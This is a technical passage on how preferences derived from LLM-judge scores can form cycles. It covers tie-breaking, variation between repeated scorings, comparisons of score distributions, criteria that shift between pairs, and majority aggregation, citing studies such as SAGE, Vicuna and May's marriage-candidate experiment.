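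A tie-breaker produces more cycles when it tends to oppose the scores than when it tends to agree with them. If friendlier responses are usually less accurate, as in the bread example, using friendliness to break ties in accuracy is particularly likely to produce cycles.

### Breaking exact ties

If only equal scores count as ties, a tie-breaker that ranks the responses can't create a cycle. In a cycle, each response beats the next, and the last beats the first. From each winner to the response it beat, the score either falls or, if the tie-breaker decided the pair, stays the same. The cycle ends at the score it started from, so the score can never fall. Every response in the cycle must therefore have the same score, and the tie-breaker must have decided every comparison, which is impossible because a ranking has no cycles.

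Any cycle can only come from the tie-breaker, so it stays within a group of tied responses. Suppose A scores 8, and B, C and D all score 6. If direct comparisons break the ties, the judge might prefer B to C, C to D and D to B. These three then form a cycle, but A still ranks above all of them.

Coarser scores produce larger tied groups, so the tie-breaker decides more comparisons. If every response gets the same score, the final preferences are the direct comparisons, including all their cycles. With tie rates like those in Landesberg's main test, direct comparison would decide about two-thirds of pairs, and the tied group would nearly always include the top response. Coarse scores remove fewer of the cycles that direct comparison produces, but they can't create these cycles themselves.

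Random tie-breaking can create preference cycles if each tied pair gets a new coin flip. Giving each response one random number and using it in every comparison avoids this.

A tie-breaker can be transitive and still make the preferences worse. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores using the length of each response, which broke many ties, often in favor of the wrong response. Recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points on average, but the share of untied pairs on which the judges agreed with the reference fell by 3.7 points.

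An evaluator can ignore small gaps without risking cycles by rounding the scores and breaking ties only between equal rounded scores. In the bread example, A and B both round to 4 and C rounds to 3. B then ranks ahead of A on friendliness, and C comes last. The drawback is that the boundary between B and C is arbitrary.

Another option is to add the two scores, for example by counting each point of friendliness as a tenth of a point of accuracy. Each response then has a single number, so the preferences are transitive. But friendliness now affects every comparison, even when the accuracy scores are far apart.

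## Scores that vary from one reading to the next

An LLM judge that reads the same response twice may give it an 8 the first time and a 7 the second. Storing one score per response keeps the derived preferences transitive, but scoring the responses again for each comparison can produce cycles.

Evaluators can rescore a response by accident. A program that compares two responses by scoring both will score a response again each time it appears in a comparison, unless the program saves the earlier score.

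### The chance of a cycle

Let $p_{AB}$ be the chance that a new score for A is higher than a new score for B. If every comparison uses new, independent scores, the three results are independent too, so their chances multiply. A strict cycle can run in either direction, which gives

$$P(\text{cycle}) = p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA} + p_{BA}\,p_{CB}\,p_{AC}.$$

If scores never tie and the three responses are equally good, each response has a 0.5 chance of beating any other, and the total chance of a cycle is 25%, the same as if coin flips decided the comparisons.

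Now suppose that A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so the odds of A beating C are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a chance of 84.5%. The chance of a cycle is then

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.155 + 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.845 \approx 0.15.$$

The two terms are equal, at about 7.6% each. They are always equal in the Bradley–Terry model, so the direction of a cycle is no evidence of which response is better.

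The formula also works when scores can tie, as long as each $p$ is the chance of an outright win. The earlier judge gave scores of 7, 8 and 9 with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. If the responses are equally good, two new scores tie 38% of the time, and each response wins 31% of the time. Strict cycles then make up 6% of triads, mixed cases 22% and intransitive ties 27%. In total, more than half of triads are non-transitive, compared with 25% for a judge whose scores never tie.

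Xu and colleagues' suspicion about coarse ratings is partly right when scores change between comparisons. A coarse scale makes strict cycles rarer, but it can make violations of transitivity more common overall.

### Keeping one score

Storing one score per response makes cycles impossible, but it doesn't make the individual comparisons more accurate. In the Bradley–Terry example, B still has a 30% chance of outscoring A, and rerunning the evaluation might produce a different ranking.

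Storing an average of several readings for each response also rules out cycles, and it makes mistakes less likely. Calculating a new average for each comparison makes cycles rarer, but they can still occur. Suppose the random variation in scores follows a normal distribution with the same spread for every response, and single readings favour A over B and B over C 70% of the time. If each comparison uses the average of five new readings per response, both figures rise to 88%, and A beats C 99% of the time. The chance of a cycle falls from about 15% to 2%.

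When the responses are equally good, taking new averages for each comparison leaves the chance of a cycle at 25%, assuming no ties. Either response in a pair is equally likely to have the higher average, however many readings each average contains.

Scoring responses again for each comparison doesn't save work either. If 20 responses are compared in all pairs, the judge reads each one 19 times, even with only one new reading per comparison. The evaluator could average the 19 resulting scores into one stored score without any more readings. An evaluator who takes extra readings only for close pairs should likewise use the updated averages in every other comparison involving those responses.

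### How much repeated scores differ

The variation depends heavily on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models scored each response 50 times at temperature 1. Scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a 10-point scale, and this variation accounted for 45% of the total variance. That share is high partly because the responses were deliberately close in quality.

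GPT-4.1-mini's average gap between paired responses is 0.36 points. If we assume the variation is normally distributed and ignore rounding, a response that is better by that much would win about 66% of comparisons when both responses are scored again each time. Three responses, each 0.36 points better than the next, would form a cycle about 18% of the time.

Lower temperatures make scores much steadier. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes a test in which a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation was 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0. The responses were designed to show different levels of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The judge's average scores tracked those levels equally well at all three temperatures, with a rank correlation of about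 0.88.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical scores. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) explains that hosted models often process several users' requests together, and some send different inputs through different parts of the network. Both can change the output from one run to the next.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, estimated how much of the variation between readings comes from temperature. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The standard deviation between readings was about 43 points. Eleven of the judges then scored a smaller set at temperature 0. Temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between readings, depending on the judge, and one judge was fully consistent at temperature 0.

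This remaining variation can change the preferences derived from scores. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges score ten models' answers to the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench. Each judge scored every answer ten times at temperature 0. For each pair of models, Ayyagari derived a preference from the scores in each run and measured how often two runs disagreed, counting a change from a win to a tie as a disagreement.

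| Judge | Average score on MT-Bench | Preferences that differed between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.90 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.58 | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.33 | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.64 | 14.7% |

These figures may be too low, because the cloud platform that hosted all four judges could sometimes have returned a saved answer. Gemini's scores also clustered near the top of the scale, where many answers probably tied in every run. An evaluator who takes each comparison from a different run could end up with a cycle, although a disagreement between runs isn't itself a cycle.

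Other tests at low or moderate temperatures found that most scores repeat exactly. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs at temperature 0. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B graded lists of facts five times at temperature 0.7, and 86% to 90% of the scores were identical in all five runs. Each model's average score varied by no more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a benchmark average can be stable even when one score in ten changes.

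A judge's consistency also depends on the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that Qwen 3 gave the same judgment across three runs in only 61% of MT-Bench cases. On SummEval, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were consistent when rating coherence but very inconsistent when rating fluency.

Evaluators can't always choose temperature 0. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), the GPT models' temperature could be changed only with reasoning switched off. At temperature 1 and the lowest reasoning setting, the four models tested still scored consistently across repeated runs, with a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement. Storing scores is the simpler safeguard because it works at any temperature.

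A judge's scores can be consistent and still be wrong. Sunkavalli estimated that one or two readings were enough for each judge to meet a conventional standard of consistency. Yet on three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human scores than two trained human raters were from each other.

Stored scores can also become out of date. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average essay score fell by 133 points. If an evaluator scored A and B with the older version and C with the newer one, the scores would still produce a ranking, but C would probably rank too low.

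### Comparing whole score distributions

An evaluator can use the judge's score distribution instead of collecting repeated scores. If the judge scores without explaining itself first, the distribution from a single call shows how often each score would appear in repeated readings at temperature 1.

The distribution is narrower when the judge explains its reasoning first. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that a short explanation cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distributions on MT-Bench from about 0.9 points to 0.3 on a nine-point scale. They suggest that the judge follows one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. Another reading might follow a different line and produce a different distribution, so evaluators should store distributions just as they store scores.

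Different ways of picking a winner from two score distributions can give different results. Suppose the judge always gives bread response B a 7. It gives C a 9 with probability 60%, when C's friendliness raises the score, and a 4 with probability 40%, when the mistake about the warm kitchen lowers it.

| Method | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 7 | 9 | C |
| Median | 7 | 9 | C |
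| Mean | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| First percentile | 7 | 4 | B |
| Risk-adjusted mean | 7 | 5.1 | B |
| Quantiles | Ahead at 40% of levels | Ahead at 60% of levels | C |
| Probability of superiority | Wins 40% of draws | Wins 60% of draws | C |

The risk-adjusted mean subtracts a penalty for the chance of a low score. If $X$ is a score drawn from the distribution and $\mu$ is its mean, the adjusted score is

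$$\mu - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\mu - X,\, 0)^2\right]}.$$

Only scores below the mean add to the penalty. C has one such score, a 4, which is 3 points below the mean and has a probability of 40%. C's penalty is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 3^2} \approx 1.9$.

Probability of superiority imagines drawing one score for each response, independently, and asks which is more likely to be higher:

$$\text{PS}(B, C) = P(X_B > X_C) - P(X_B < X_C).$$

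Here it is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so C wins. The quantile method instead lines up the two distributions from lowest to highest and compares them at each level, the lowest scores with the lowest and the middle scores with the middle:

$$\text{QT}(B, C) = \int_0^1 \operatorname{sgn}\big(Q_B(u) - Q_C(u)\big)\,du.$$

$Q_B(u)$ is the score at quantile level $u$ of B's distribution, so $Q_B(0.5)$ is B's median score. The sign function $\operatorname{sgn}$ is +1 when B is ahead, −1 when C is ahead and 0 when they are tied.

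The first five methods in the table reduce each response to one number, so their preferences are always transitive. Quantiles and probability of superiority compare two distributions without first reducing each to one number, so they can produce cycles even when every distribution is fixed.

### Intransitive dice

Suppose a judge on a nine-point scale gives each of the bread responses three possible scores, all equally likely:

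| Response | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each response has a mean score of 5. A's three scores and B's three scores form nine equally likely pairs. A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, but its 9 beats all three of B's scores, so A wins five of the nine pairs. B's 6 beats C's 3 and 5, and its 8 beats all three of C's scores, so B wins five of nine against C. C's 3 beats A's 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat A's 2 and 4, so C wins five of nine against A.

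So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. The quantile method gives the same cycle by a wider margin, with A ahead of B in the lowest and highest columns, B ahead of C in the middle and highest, and C ahead of A in the lowest and middle.

The methods that reduce each response to one number order the responses differently, but none produces a cycle. The means all tie. The medians rank the responses B, C, A. The first percentile and the risk-adjusted mean both rank them C, A, B.

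Mathematicians call sets of distributions like this intransitive dice. *Meta-intransitive Systems of Independent Random Variables and Fractals* (Lebedev, 2024) takes these three from the rows of the Lo Shu, an ancient Chinese magic square. Trybuła and Steinhaus first studied the problem using the example of iron bars from three factories. In pairwise tests, bars from the first factory could break more often than bars from the second, the second factory's more often than the third's, and the third's more often than the first's.

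Repeating a comparison and counting the wins can make a cycle of this kind more likely. If an evaluator draws new scores once for each pair in the example above, a strict cycle appears 26% of the time. If the evaluator draws new scores 1,001 times for each pair and prefers the response with more wins, a cycle is almost certain, because each response has a small but real advantage over the next. Averaging each response's scores instead would put all three close to 5.

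The same thing can happen with a handful of stored readings. Suppose a judge reads each bread response three times and gives the scores in the table. An evaluator who compares the averages finds three ties, but one who pairs every reading of one response with every reading of another and counts the wins finds a cycle. Storing the readings therefore prevents a cycle only if the evaluator combines them into one number per response before comparing.

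There is a limit to how decisive such a cycle can be. For three independent scores, the smallest of the three winning chances can't exceed $(\sqrt{5} - 1)/2$, or about 61.8%. Lebedev gives the limit for a cycle of $m$ responses:

$$1 - \frac{1}{4\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{m+2}\right)}.$$

The highest chance of superiority that every response in a cycle can have over the next is 2/3 for four responses, and it approaches 3/4 as the cycle gets longer without reaching it. An evaluator who declares a winner only when its chance of superiority is at least 75% therefore can't get a strict cycle of any length. But all closer pairs become ties, and those ties need not be transitive.

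Cycles also require distributions with different shapes. Suppose each response's score is its mean plus random variation drawn from the same distribution for every response. The difference between two independent draws of that variation is equally likely to be positive or negative, so any preference between two responses favors the one with the higher mean, which rules out a cycle. In the dice example, A usually scores low but sometimes very high, B usually scores high but sometimes very low, and C is symmetrical.

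### How often real score distributions form cycles

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether this happens with real judges. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B score MT-Bench responses on a nine-point scale, compared the score distributions using quantiles and probability of superiority, and counted the intransitive triads. The table lists these rates beside those already given for direct comparisons that use averaged probabilities. The last column gives the rates when the evaluator instead takes a verdict from each order and records a tie if the two conflict.

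| Judge | Explanation first | Quantiles | Probability of superiority | Direct, averaged probabilities | Direct, combined verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 21.8% |

Wang, Zhang and Choi call the rates for quantiles and probability of superiority negligible compared with those for direct comparison. That is clearly true for Llama, but for GPT-4o, probability of superiority did only slightly better than direct comparison with averaged probabilities. Their definition of transitivity also counts violations that involve ties, so the rates include more than strict cycles. Ties from conflicting verdicts probably explain much of the last column, especially for Llama, which is more sensitive to response order.

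The low rates make sense because the distributions were narrow. Their standard deviations averaged less than one point, compared with 2.9 points for A and B in the dice example and 1.6 for C. Distributions that narrow rarely overlap in a way that produces a cycle. The rates could be different on a 99-point scale, where GPT-4o's probabilities bunch around multiples of 5, but the test did not include such a scale.

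Ranking by the mean score rules out cycles and was about as accurate as either method in the same paper.

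## Criteria that change from one pair to the next

A response may get different scores in different comparisons because of random variation or because the standard changes. The evaluator may use a new rubric or judge for the next pair, or the judge may react to the other response in the prompt. Scoring each pair repeatedly and averaging the results doesn't correct for a changing standard, because the same distortion can appear in every score.

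### One standard for every response

Criteria are consistent if the judge scores every response to a prompt by the same standard, no matter which responses the evaluator later compares. The standard includes the criteria, the weight of each one, and the level of quality each score stands for. A bad standard is still consistent if it stays the same.

Suppose the judge has scored the bread responses on three criteria:

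| Response | Accuracy | Style | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 2 |

An evaluator who decides each pair on a different criterion can produce a cycle. For example, A beats B on accuracy, B beats C on brevity, and C beats A on style. This can happen without any randomness, even if the evaluator has stored all nine scores, one for each response on each criterion. Averaging each response's three scores would again remove the cycle and rank B first, A second and C third.

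Two criteria are enough to produce the same cycle. Accuracy ranks the responses A, B, C, so the cycle appears if style decides only the comparison between A and C, and favors C. When two criteria rank responses independently, and one decides two of the three pairs while the other decides the third, one triad in six is cyclic. If a different, unrelated criterion decides each pair, one in four is cyclic, the same as for coin flips. Cycles are rarer if the criteria tend to agree.

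### Scores that depend on the opponent

In joint scoring, the standard can shift even if the rubric stays the same. Wang, Zhang and Choi prompted the judge to compare the two responses before rating each from 1 to 9, so each rating could depend on the other response.

Suppose a judge scores the bread responses in pairs on a five-point scale. It gives A a 4 and B a 3, then B a 4 and C a 3, then C a 4 and A a 3. Each response gets a 4 against one opponent and a 3 against the other, so the three verdicts form a strict cycle.

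LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which introduced the chatbot of that name, gives an early example of scores that changed with the opponent. GPT-4 read Vicuna's answers to 80 questions alongside those of one other chatbot at a time and scored both on a 10-point scale.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
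| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna averaged 8.8 points per question when scored alongside Alpaca and 8.0 alongside ChatGPT. Random variation would mostly cancel out over 80 questions, so the change of opponent probably caused the gap. LMSYS reported that Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, based on the comparison between those two models. Vicuna's total from the Alpaca comparison would have been higher than ChatGPT's.

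Scores like these don't necessarily produce cycles. Let $s(A \mid B)$ be A's score when it appears next to B, and let $q(A)$ be a fixed score for A. Suppose that putting A and B together shifts both scores by the same amount, $d_{AB}$:

$$s(A \mid B) = q(A) + d_{AB}, \qquad s(B \mid A) = q(B) + d_{AB}.$$

The shift cancels when we subtract one score from the other, leaving $q(A) - q(B)$. The verdicts then depend only on the fixed scores, so they form a weak order even if the shift differs for every pair.

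Equal shifts guarantee transitivity, but some unequal shifts also preserve it. For example, a judge might lower each response's score in proportion to its opponent's quality, so that $s(A \mid B) = q(A) - kq(B)$ for some positive $k$. The difference between the two scores is then $(1 + k)(q(A) - q(B))$, which widens the quality gap but never reverses it. Vicuna's lower totals against the two strongest chatbots could reflect this effect.

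A strict cycle requires a shift that favours one response enough to reverse the preference in at least one pair. This could happen if C's friendliness made A look dry and lowered A's score by two points, while A's presence didn't change C's score.

Rounding can make preferences intransitive even when the judge shifts both scores in a pair equally. Suppose A, B and C have fixed scores of 7.4, 7.0 and 6.6, and the judge gives only whole numbers. If it adds 0.2 to both scores in the first pair, A gets 8 and B gets 7. If it subtracts 0.3 from both in the second pair, B gets 7 and C gets 6. With no shift in the third, A and C both get 7. A beats B and B beats C, but A ties with C. Equal shifts still can't produce a strict cycle, because rounding never puts the lower score ahead.

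Some evidence suggests that a response can affect a model's judgments of the other responses in the prompt unequally. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three responses at a time, then replaced one response, kept the other two in the same places in the prompt, and checked whether their relative ranking reversed. With the 8B model, it reversed in 10.5% of cases when the replaced response came last in the prompt and 17.0% when it came first. With the 70B model, the figures were 7.1% and 13.5%. Equal effects on the two responses could not have reversed their ranking, but random variation may explain some of the reversals, because Tripathi and colleagues don't describe repeating the ranking with all three responses unchanged.

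*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) ran a related test in which four judges chose the best of three answers. The third answer was either a near-copy of one of the other two or, as a control, an unrelated answer of matching strength. Judges were less likely to choose the original over the remaining answer when the third was a near-copy. However, a near-copy can take choices away from the original without lowering the judge's opinion of it. In the paper's model, when the judge sees only two answers, similarity only rescales the gap between them, so it would not cause a cycle among pairs.

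An evaluator can remove cycles from joint scoring by averaging all of a response's scores before comparing it with others. In the example with scores of 4 and 3, all three responses average 3.5, so they tie.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a model with pairwise comparisons. For each prompt, the model generates 16 responses, which are arranged in a circle, and a judge compares each one with its two neighbours. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for all pairs. In each comparison, the judge scores both responses from 1 to 5, and a separate ranking score breaks ties. A response's basic reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons.

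Each response gets one number, so the rewards form a ranking. But the rewards may not be fair, because two equally good responses could get different rewards if one is compared with stronger responses.

### Changing the rubric or the judge

Using a different rubric for each prompt is harmless if the evaluator compares only responses to the same prompt. For example, a question about bread and a request for a poem can have different rubrics without this causing a cycle among the responses to the bread question. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model writes the rubric from the prompt alone, so it can't tailor the criteria to a particular pair.

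*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that evaluators can derive pairwise preferences from rubric scores when both responses share a rubric. For these preferences to be transitive, the same rubric must also apply to the other pairs. If A and B share one rubric while B and C share another, each comparison may be fair on its own, but the combined verdicts can form a cycle.

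Rubrics that a judge writes after seeing the responses carry more risk. The prompt in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) shows the judge all the candidate responses and has it define a rubric before scoring each one. The candidates may influence the rubric, but a single call gives each one score under the same rubric, so no cycle can occur. If an evaluator ran the prompt separately on each pair, the judge could write a new rubric for each. The same risk applies to the judges DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, which generate their own criteria, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

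Comparing responses can still be a good way to improve a rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives an example in which a rubric rewards answers for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. Two answers say so and get full marks, although one adds an unnecessary detail. Comparing them could suggest a new criterion that penalizes such details. The standard stays consistent if the evaluator then applies this criterion to every response, but cycles become possible if the evaluator applies it only to that pair.

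Using a different judge for each pair can also produce a cycle, since each judge may rank the responses differently. Having two judges each score one response in a pair is riskier still. Suppose a lenient judge gives every response an 8 and a strict judge gives every response a 6. If the lenient judge scores A in the pair A and B, B in the pair B and C, and C in the pair C and A, while the strict judge scores the other response each time, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by 8 to 6. This cycle occurs even though both judges rate the three responses as equally good.

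Two judges given the same rubric may apply different standards. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, reports an average score of 0.600 from one judge and 1.259 from another. The second judge rarely gave a 0, probably because it took a clause written by the researchers for only some of the seven criteria and applied it to all of them.

Switching from the first judge to the second halfway through separate scoring would unfairly favour the later responses. The stored scores would still form a ranking, as they would with an updated judge. A cycle becomes possible if the evaluator rescores some responses with the new judge and uses their old scores in some comparisons and their new scores in others.

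### SAGE's two measures

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues argue that judges often change their criteria from one pair of answers to another, even when the question is the same. They call this "situational preference". Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are closer in quality. Judges compare all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders and can declare ties.

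The first measure, intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of pairs that fail the swap test. The second, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a weak order:

$$\text{TOV} = \min_O \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbf{1}\left[y_{ij} \neq p_{ij}\right].$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the judge's verdict when answer $i$ comes first, and $p_{ij}$ is the verdict that the weak order $O$ implies. The sum counts the verdicts that differ, and the minimum is over all weak orders. Each question has 30 verdicts, because the two presentation orders of a pair count separately.

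A pair that fails the swap test adds at least 1 to TOV, because no weak order can match both of its verdicts, so TOV is at least 15 times IPI. The last column of the table gives this minimum for the hard set.

| Judge | IPI, easy | TOV, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, hard | Minimum TOV from swap failures, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 1.09 | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 2.16 | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
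| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 2.50 | 50.2% | 7.87 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 3.41 | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 4.43 | 46.4% | 7.69 | 6.96 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 general-purpose models tested. The paper's abstract describes both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the figure for GPT-5-Chat was 43.6%.

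Swap failures account for at least 90% of TOV for every judge in the table. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, only 0.33 changes per question remain once they are subtracted. Since changes come in whole numbers, at most about a third of questions could still have a violation after choosing the better of the two verdicts for each inconsistent pair. TOV is therefore mostly a second measure of order effects and random variation, and a high value doesn't mean a judge produced many cycles.

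All the judges did much worse on the hard set, but this needn't mean that their criteria shifted more. As Brocai and Becker argue, close pairs cause most inconsistency anyway.

Feng and colleagues also tested 20 graduate students on a sample of 50 questions. On the hard set, the students' IPI was 33.2% and their TOV was 6.52. Swap failures account for 4.98 of that TOV, a smaller share than for the models. The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so part of the inconsistency may come from people with different standards judging different pairs.

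### Fixing the rubric

Feng and colleagues tested whether shifting criteria cause inconsistency by having a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. On the hard set, this reduced IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. For comparison, Skywork-Critic, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for judging, had 23% lower IPI and 25% lower TOV than the original model.

Feng and colleagues conclude that judges have "extreme situational preferences" and that explicit rubrics can substantially reduce them. Their experiment shows that a fixed rubric can make direct comparisons more consistent, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the inconsistency.

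IPI can't detect criteria that change from one pair to the next. Both orders of a pair contain the same two answers, so a judge whose criteria depended only on which answers it was comparing would pass every swap test. The drop in IPI must come from smaller order effects, less random variation, or more consistent criteria across two readings of the same pair.

TOV can detect criteria that change between pairs, but it fell by less than the drop in swap failures alone would predict. A typical judge on the hard set has an IPI of 40% and a TOV of 6.3, of which swap failures account for at least 6.0. After the reported reductions, TOV would be about 5.6 and swap failures would account for 5.0 of it, so the part they don't explain would have grown from 0.3 to 0.6. This could happen because a contradiction becomes harder to resolve once the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. The experiment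 therefore doesn't show that cycles became rarer.

The fixed rubric may also have helped simply by giving the judge criteria written for the particular question. The judge's usual prompt names only general qualities such as accuracy and depth. A better comparison would have had the judge write a new rubric for every pair. If the fixed rubric still did better, the advantage would come from keeping the criteria the same.

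The judge also continued to see two answers at a time, so it could weigh the same written criteria differently from pair to pair.

The evidence linking consistency to accuracy is mixed here too. Across the 13 models, those with higher IPI and TOV also tended to make more errors on questions from RewardBench 2, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.88. But *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) found that giving a judge model-written rubrics often lowered its accuracy on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Even Rubric-ARM, which trains one model to write rubrics and another to use them, did better when its judge had no rubric.

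## Majorities over criteria, prompts and judges

Evaluators who rank whole models must combine results from many prompts, often by counting wins. This breaks the last premise of the transitivity guarantee, that a single comparison settles each preference. Majority preferences between models can form a cycle even if one judge scores every response once, by the same standard, and these scores rank the responses to each prompt.

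### A cycle from consistent scores

Suppose A, B and C are now three models. Each answers three prompts, and a pointwise judge scores the nine answers.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A beats B on prompts 1 and 3, B beats C on prompts 1 and 2, and C beats A on prompts 2 and 3. Each model beats the next on two of the three prompts, so the majority preferences form a strict cycle, although the averages all tie. The cycle can occur because each majority comes from a different pair of prompts.

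This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it for voters in 1785. The columns could also be three criteria for judging answers to one prompt, or three judges scoring the same answers. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) gives the example of a computer buyer who follows the majority of several consumer guides. Even if each guide ranks the computers consistently, majorities of the guides can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

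Benchmarks that report win rates can have the same problem. Without ties, a win rate above 50% means one model beat the other on a majority of prompts. In the table, each model has a 67% win rate against the next.

### May's experiment

People can produce these cycles too. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that circular preferences are to be expected when people judge by many criteria. In an informal experiment, May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage candidates, two at a time.

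| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

A is ahead of B on intelligence and wealth, B is ahead of C on intelligence and looks, and C is ahead of A on looks and wealth. All 17 students who made cyclic choices preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. If the cycles had been careless mistakes, equally likely to run either way, the chance of all 17 running in the same direction would be 1 in 65,536. May concluded that these students preferred whichever option was ahead on a majority of the criteria.

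The other 45 students ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some people use majority rule over criteria, but most of May's students did not. May concluded more broadly that utility theory fails to describe people's preferences in many economic situations.

Demanding a larger majority makes cycles harder to form. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that even a rule of preferring the option that is better on 11 of 12 criteria can produce a cycle if there are at least 12 options. Each criterion ranks the options consistently, so in a cycle of $m$ options it must fail to support at least one of the $m$ wins. The average support for a win therefore can't exceed $(m-1)/m$. Requiring more than two-thirds of the criteria rules out cycles of three, but not longer ones.

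### Comparing the rules

Whether a cycle can appear depends on how the evaluator combines the scores. The table shows the results of applying several such rules to the three models' scores.

| Rule | Result | Can it produce a strict cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | All three tie at 4 | No |
| Average, with prompt 1 counting double | A 4.25, B 4, C 3.75 | No |
| Count separate wins | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | Yes |
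| Use prompt 1, with later prompts only to break exact ties | A, then B, then C | No |
| Require a win on every prompt | No pair decided | No |

Tversky's additive-difference model, which Bar-Hillel and Margalit discuss, covers the first three rules. Let $s_k(A)$ be A's score in column $k$. The evaluator applies a function $f_k$ to the gap in each column and adds up the results:

$$D(A, B) = \sum_k f_k\big(s_k(A) - s_k(B)\big).$$

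A wins if the total is positive. If each $f_k$ only multiplies the gap by a weight, then $D(A, B)$ is the difference between two weighted sums. Each model then has a single score, its weighted sum, so the preferences between models are transitive. Majority rule keeps only the sign of each gap, so a narrow win can cancel a heavy loss.

Less drastic changes to the gaps can also cause cycles. Suppose an evaluator caps each lead at 2 points to limit the influence of extreme scores. If the scores in the table were 4, 2 and 0 instead of 5, 4 and 3, each model would beat the next by a total of 2 points.

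Averaging avoids this, but it assumes a one-point gap means the same in every column. Suppose A scores 8, 8, 8 and 2 on four prompts, and B scores 7 on all of them. B has the higher average, 7 against 6.5, but A wins on three of the four prompts. The average is the better guide if the 2 reflects a serious failure, and the majority is better if the judge made a mistake. When the columns are judges, a judge whose scores are more spread out has more influence on the average.

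Strict priority is transitive only if it moves to the next column solely when scores are exactly tied. If it also treats small differences as ties, it becomes the lexicographic semiorder that produced a cycle from accuracy and friendliness.

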